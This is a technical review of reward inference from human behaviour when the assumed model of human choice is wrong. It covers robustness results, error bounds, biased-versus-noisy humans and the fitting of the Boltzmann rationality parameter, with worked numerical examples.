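Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which false models of choice still lead to a reward equivalent to the true one. Let f be the assumed rule for turning rewards into policies and g the rule the person really follows. If the true reward is R, a learner with unlimited data observes the policy g(R) and settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The assumed rule f is robust to g if R′ is always equivalent to R. They also require that f and g differ, that f leads to an equivalent reward when f is the true rule, and that f can produce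 every policy that g can.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same best policies, or that they put all policies in the same order from best to worst. The second is stricter, and the results depend on which we use:

| Assumed rule | Real behaviour that leaves the best policies intact | Real behaviour that leaves the whole order intact |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann with ordinary optimal values | Any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the likeliest | The same rule with a different β |
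| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The same rule with a different β |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred reward. β can differ from one reward function to another, but it must be the same in every state. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover people who make noisier choices in harder situations.

The order can change even when the best option stays the same. Suppose a person chooses among options worth 2, 1 and 0 with frequencies of 51%, 26% and 23%. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann model infers rewards of 0.80, 0.12 and 0. A machine then uses these rewards to choose between the middle option for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best option and a 60% chance of the worst. The gamble is truly worth 0.8 and the middle option 1, but the inferred rewards value the gamble at 0.32 and the middle option at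 0.12, so the machine wrongly chooses the gamble.

The condition for keeping the best policies is a weak form of monotonicity, so it fails in cases such as the two coin tickets with shared errors.

In each of these cases, the learner cannot detect the error from the model's fit, because a Boltzmann model with a free reward fits perfectly whether the inferred reward is right or wrong.

### A small error that reverses a decision

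Skalse and Abate also prove that neither guarantee holds if the discount factor or the beliefs about where actions lead are wrong, except in special cases, such as environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

We can see this with the traveller who moves between town and a lake cabin. Suppose a morning at the cabin is worth 0.2 more than one in town, and the bus costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving to the cabin for good is worth 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, more than the fare. But this traveller is short-sighted and plans as if the discount factor were 0.5. With β at 1, they leave town on 29.5% of mornings and leave the cabin on 24.4%.

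A machine that assumes 0.9 can match both percentages exactly. It infers the correct fare but estimates the cabin's extra value at only 0.084. It therefore calculates the benefit of moving there as 9 × 0.084 = 0.76, which is less than the fare, and advises the traveller to stay in town.

Given the true rewards, the model would have predicted 33.3% and 21.3%, within four percentage points of the actual behaviour. Skalse and Abate expect that a slightly wrong discount factor will usually lead to similar policies, but under their definition any difference is a failure, so the definition doesn't measure how bad the failure is.

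### How large the error can get

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure the size of the errors. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(true probability / predicted probability) over the person's actions. The divergence is zero when the predictions are exactly right.

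Their first result is discouraging. If actions can vary continuously, then for any finite set of demonstrations there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest squared difference between any two candidate rewards.

The proof uses a hypothetical person who follows the model except for a strong attraction to tiny ranges of actions around the observed ones. These ranges contain all the data but are so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence. The observed actions are the person's most likely ones, but when actions are continuous, even the most likely ones can have a very small total probability. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this construction is adversarial and unlikely in practice.

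Their second result gives a limit on the error:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence at the true reward

It requires the log of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c. This condition is called strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues assume it for both the person and the model. With unlimited data, the model alone has to satisfy it, and the argument is short:

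1. The learner chooses the θ that minimises the average of −log(predicted probability). Up to a constant, this average is the KL divergence between the person and the model.
2. At the true θ, the average therefore exceeds its minimum by no more than the divergence there.
3. Because of the curvature, the average rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the minimum. The true θ therefore can't be far from the inferred one.

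For example, suppose one option is worth 0.53 more than another and β is 1. The model predicts that people choose the better option 63% of the time, but they actually choose it 70% of the time. The learner therefore infers a gap of 0.85, which is off by 0.32, even though the divergence is only 0.011. If the candidate rewards imply choice probabilities between 10% and 90%, c is 0.09 and the error can be at most 0.49. If the probabilities range from 1% to 99%, the limit rises to about 1.5, so the guarantee is weaker when people might choose very consistently. Because the formula limits the squared error, halving the limit on the error requires a quarter of the divergence.

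Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is best if a reward is low or high, but not if it is in between.

They also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases. For short-sightedness, the limit is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but it can be very loose. For the short-sighted traveller, the limit is 32, while the actual divergence is about 0.003.

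The formula limits how large the error in the reward can be, but not how much that error can reduce performance. The reward for the traveller's cabin was off by only 0.116, but that was enough to reverse the decision. Hong and colleagues note that some new environments can amplify small errors in the reward, which is why they did not try to bound the loss in performance.

In simulations of short-sighted people and people who underestimated randomness, small errors in the human model went with small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The reward parameter to be inferred was the pad's position, which the researchers knew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players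 and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the inferred position became more accurate.

This supports the idea that better models of people lead to better rewards. But the sequence of models was designed to end at the right answer, and in practice a researcher who improves a model of people may fix one bias and leave others.

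### Treating bias as noise

Chan and colleagues studied what happens when a learner mistakes a biased person for a noisy one. They simulated biases by changing one part of the equation that computes the value of a state. A smaller discount factor makes a person short-sighted, and altered transition probabilities can make them optimistic or convinced that they control random events. The learner had to work out which of 64 reward functions the simulated person had.

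Chan and colleagues scored the learner by the negative log of the probability it gave to the true reward, so a higher score is worse. A learner that ignores the behaviour and keeps a probability of 1/64 on each candidate reward scores 4.16. One that puts most of its probability on a wrong reward and only 1/1,000 on the true one scores 6.9. The researchers found that assuming a biased person follows the Boltzmann model could be worse than learning nothing.

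One of their examples is a grid with one reward near the person and another further away. A person who plans only four steps ahead never considers the distant reward and walks to the near one. A Boltzmann planner would do this only if the near reward was not much smaller than the distant one, so the learner infers that it was not much smaller, even though the person might have much preferred the distant reward.

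In many cases, the learner did better as long as its model included the right type of bias, even if the strength was wrong. For example, a learner with an incorrect model of how a short-sighted person discounts the future still did better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model.

Biases can even help a learner who models them correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their reward. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed part of their reward.

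### Fitting β to biased people

The argument for keeping the Boltzmann model is that a well-chosen β can reduce some of the error caused by its false assumptions. Chan and colleagues set β to 10, which treats people as quite reliable. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated it instead. They had each simulated person pursue four known rewards in turn, collected five responses for each and chose the β that best explained them. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five new responses.

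They compared a learner using the fitted β with one using a default β of 1 and one given the exact bias. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, and the learner given the exact bias often did much better.

Overestimating β was more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that A is worth 1 more than B or that B is worth 1 more than A. The person prefers A but picks B by mistake. The learner's probability for the truth falls as follows:

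| Assumed β | Probability that A is better, after one mistaken choice of B |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

Skalse and Abate show that a wrong β is harmless when the learner has unlimited data and can infer rewards of any size, because rescaling the reward corrects for it. This example doesn't contradict their result, because its learner has one observation and two candidate rewards of a fixed size. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a wrong β only rescales the reward, provided that the rescaled reward stays within the permitted range.

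Rescaling also can't help when a learner combines sources with different amounts of noise. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were very noisy when demonstrating a task but reliable when comparing two trajectories. No single scale corrects both, so the learner needs a separate β for each kind of feedback. β also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for, because comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were noisy but less informative when people were reliable.

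Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. They estimated β from four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth. Using the estimated β improved the results for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the learner could choose what kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to show how well the method works for people in general.

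### Useful approximation or lost content?

Fitting β can make a false model useful, but it can also hide why the model is false. If a person makes mistakes because they are short-sighted, the model can account for those mistakes with a low β, as if the person were careless. This may be good enough to infer what the person wants in one task, but it would mislead a researcher who tried to correct the mistakes by giving the person more time to think.

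The fitted model keeps some empirical content if the researcher estimates β from known rewards and then holds it fixed to predict behaviour under other known rewards. Such predictions can fail. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of optimists, the best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward to another, so a researcher who checked several known rewards would have noticed that something was wrong.

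For short-sighted people, β stayed about the same, and the Boltzmann model could fit their behaviour well. But for the most short-sighted, the inferred rewards were poor, because many rewards explained the behaviour about equally well. So neither a stable β nor a close fit shows that the inferred reward is right.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β from one pairwise comparison to the next, so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. This could improve the reward, but like a separate β for each treatment, it weakens the test unless researchers fix a rule for β in advance.

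*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares the Boltzmann model with a weaker assumption about someone who is still learning a task. The weaker assumption is only that the person's average shortfall from the best policy eventually disappears. This doesn't guarantee that we can infer the full reward, because the person may reveal little about how they rank the worse actions. The Boltzmann model does provide a guarantee, which depends on how often the person visits each state. But the paper notes that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the value of every action exactly, which is a strange assumption about a learner.

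According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the inferred reward can still be useful when the person is slightly mistaken. If their behaviour is what the model would predict for a reward close to the true one, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the person does. But the same nearby reward must explain their behaviour in every environment. A short-sighted person may not meet this condition, because the reward that explains their choices can change when the distances change.

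In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, using tasks where the rewards are known. Given enough data, this can work for people with any mixture of biases, and it came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of biased behaviour. The method doesn't model how people choose, so there is no theory of choice to refute. But it assumes that people behave in new tasks as they did in the training tasks, and that they wanted the rewards the researchers recorded for them.
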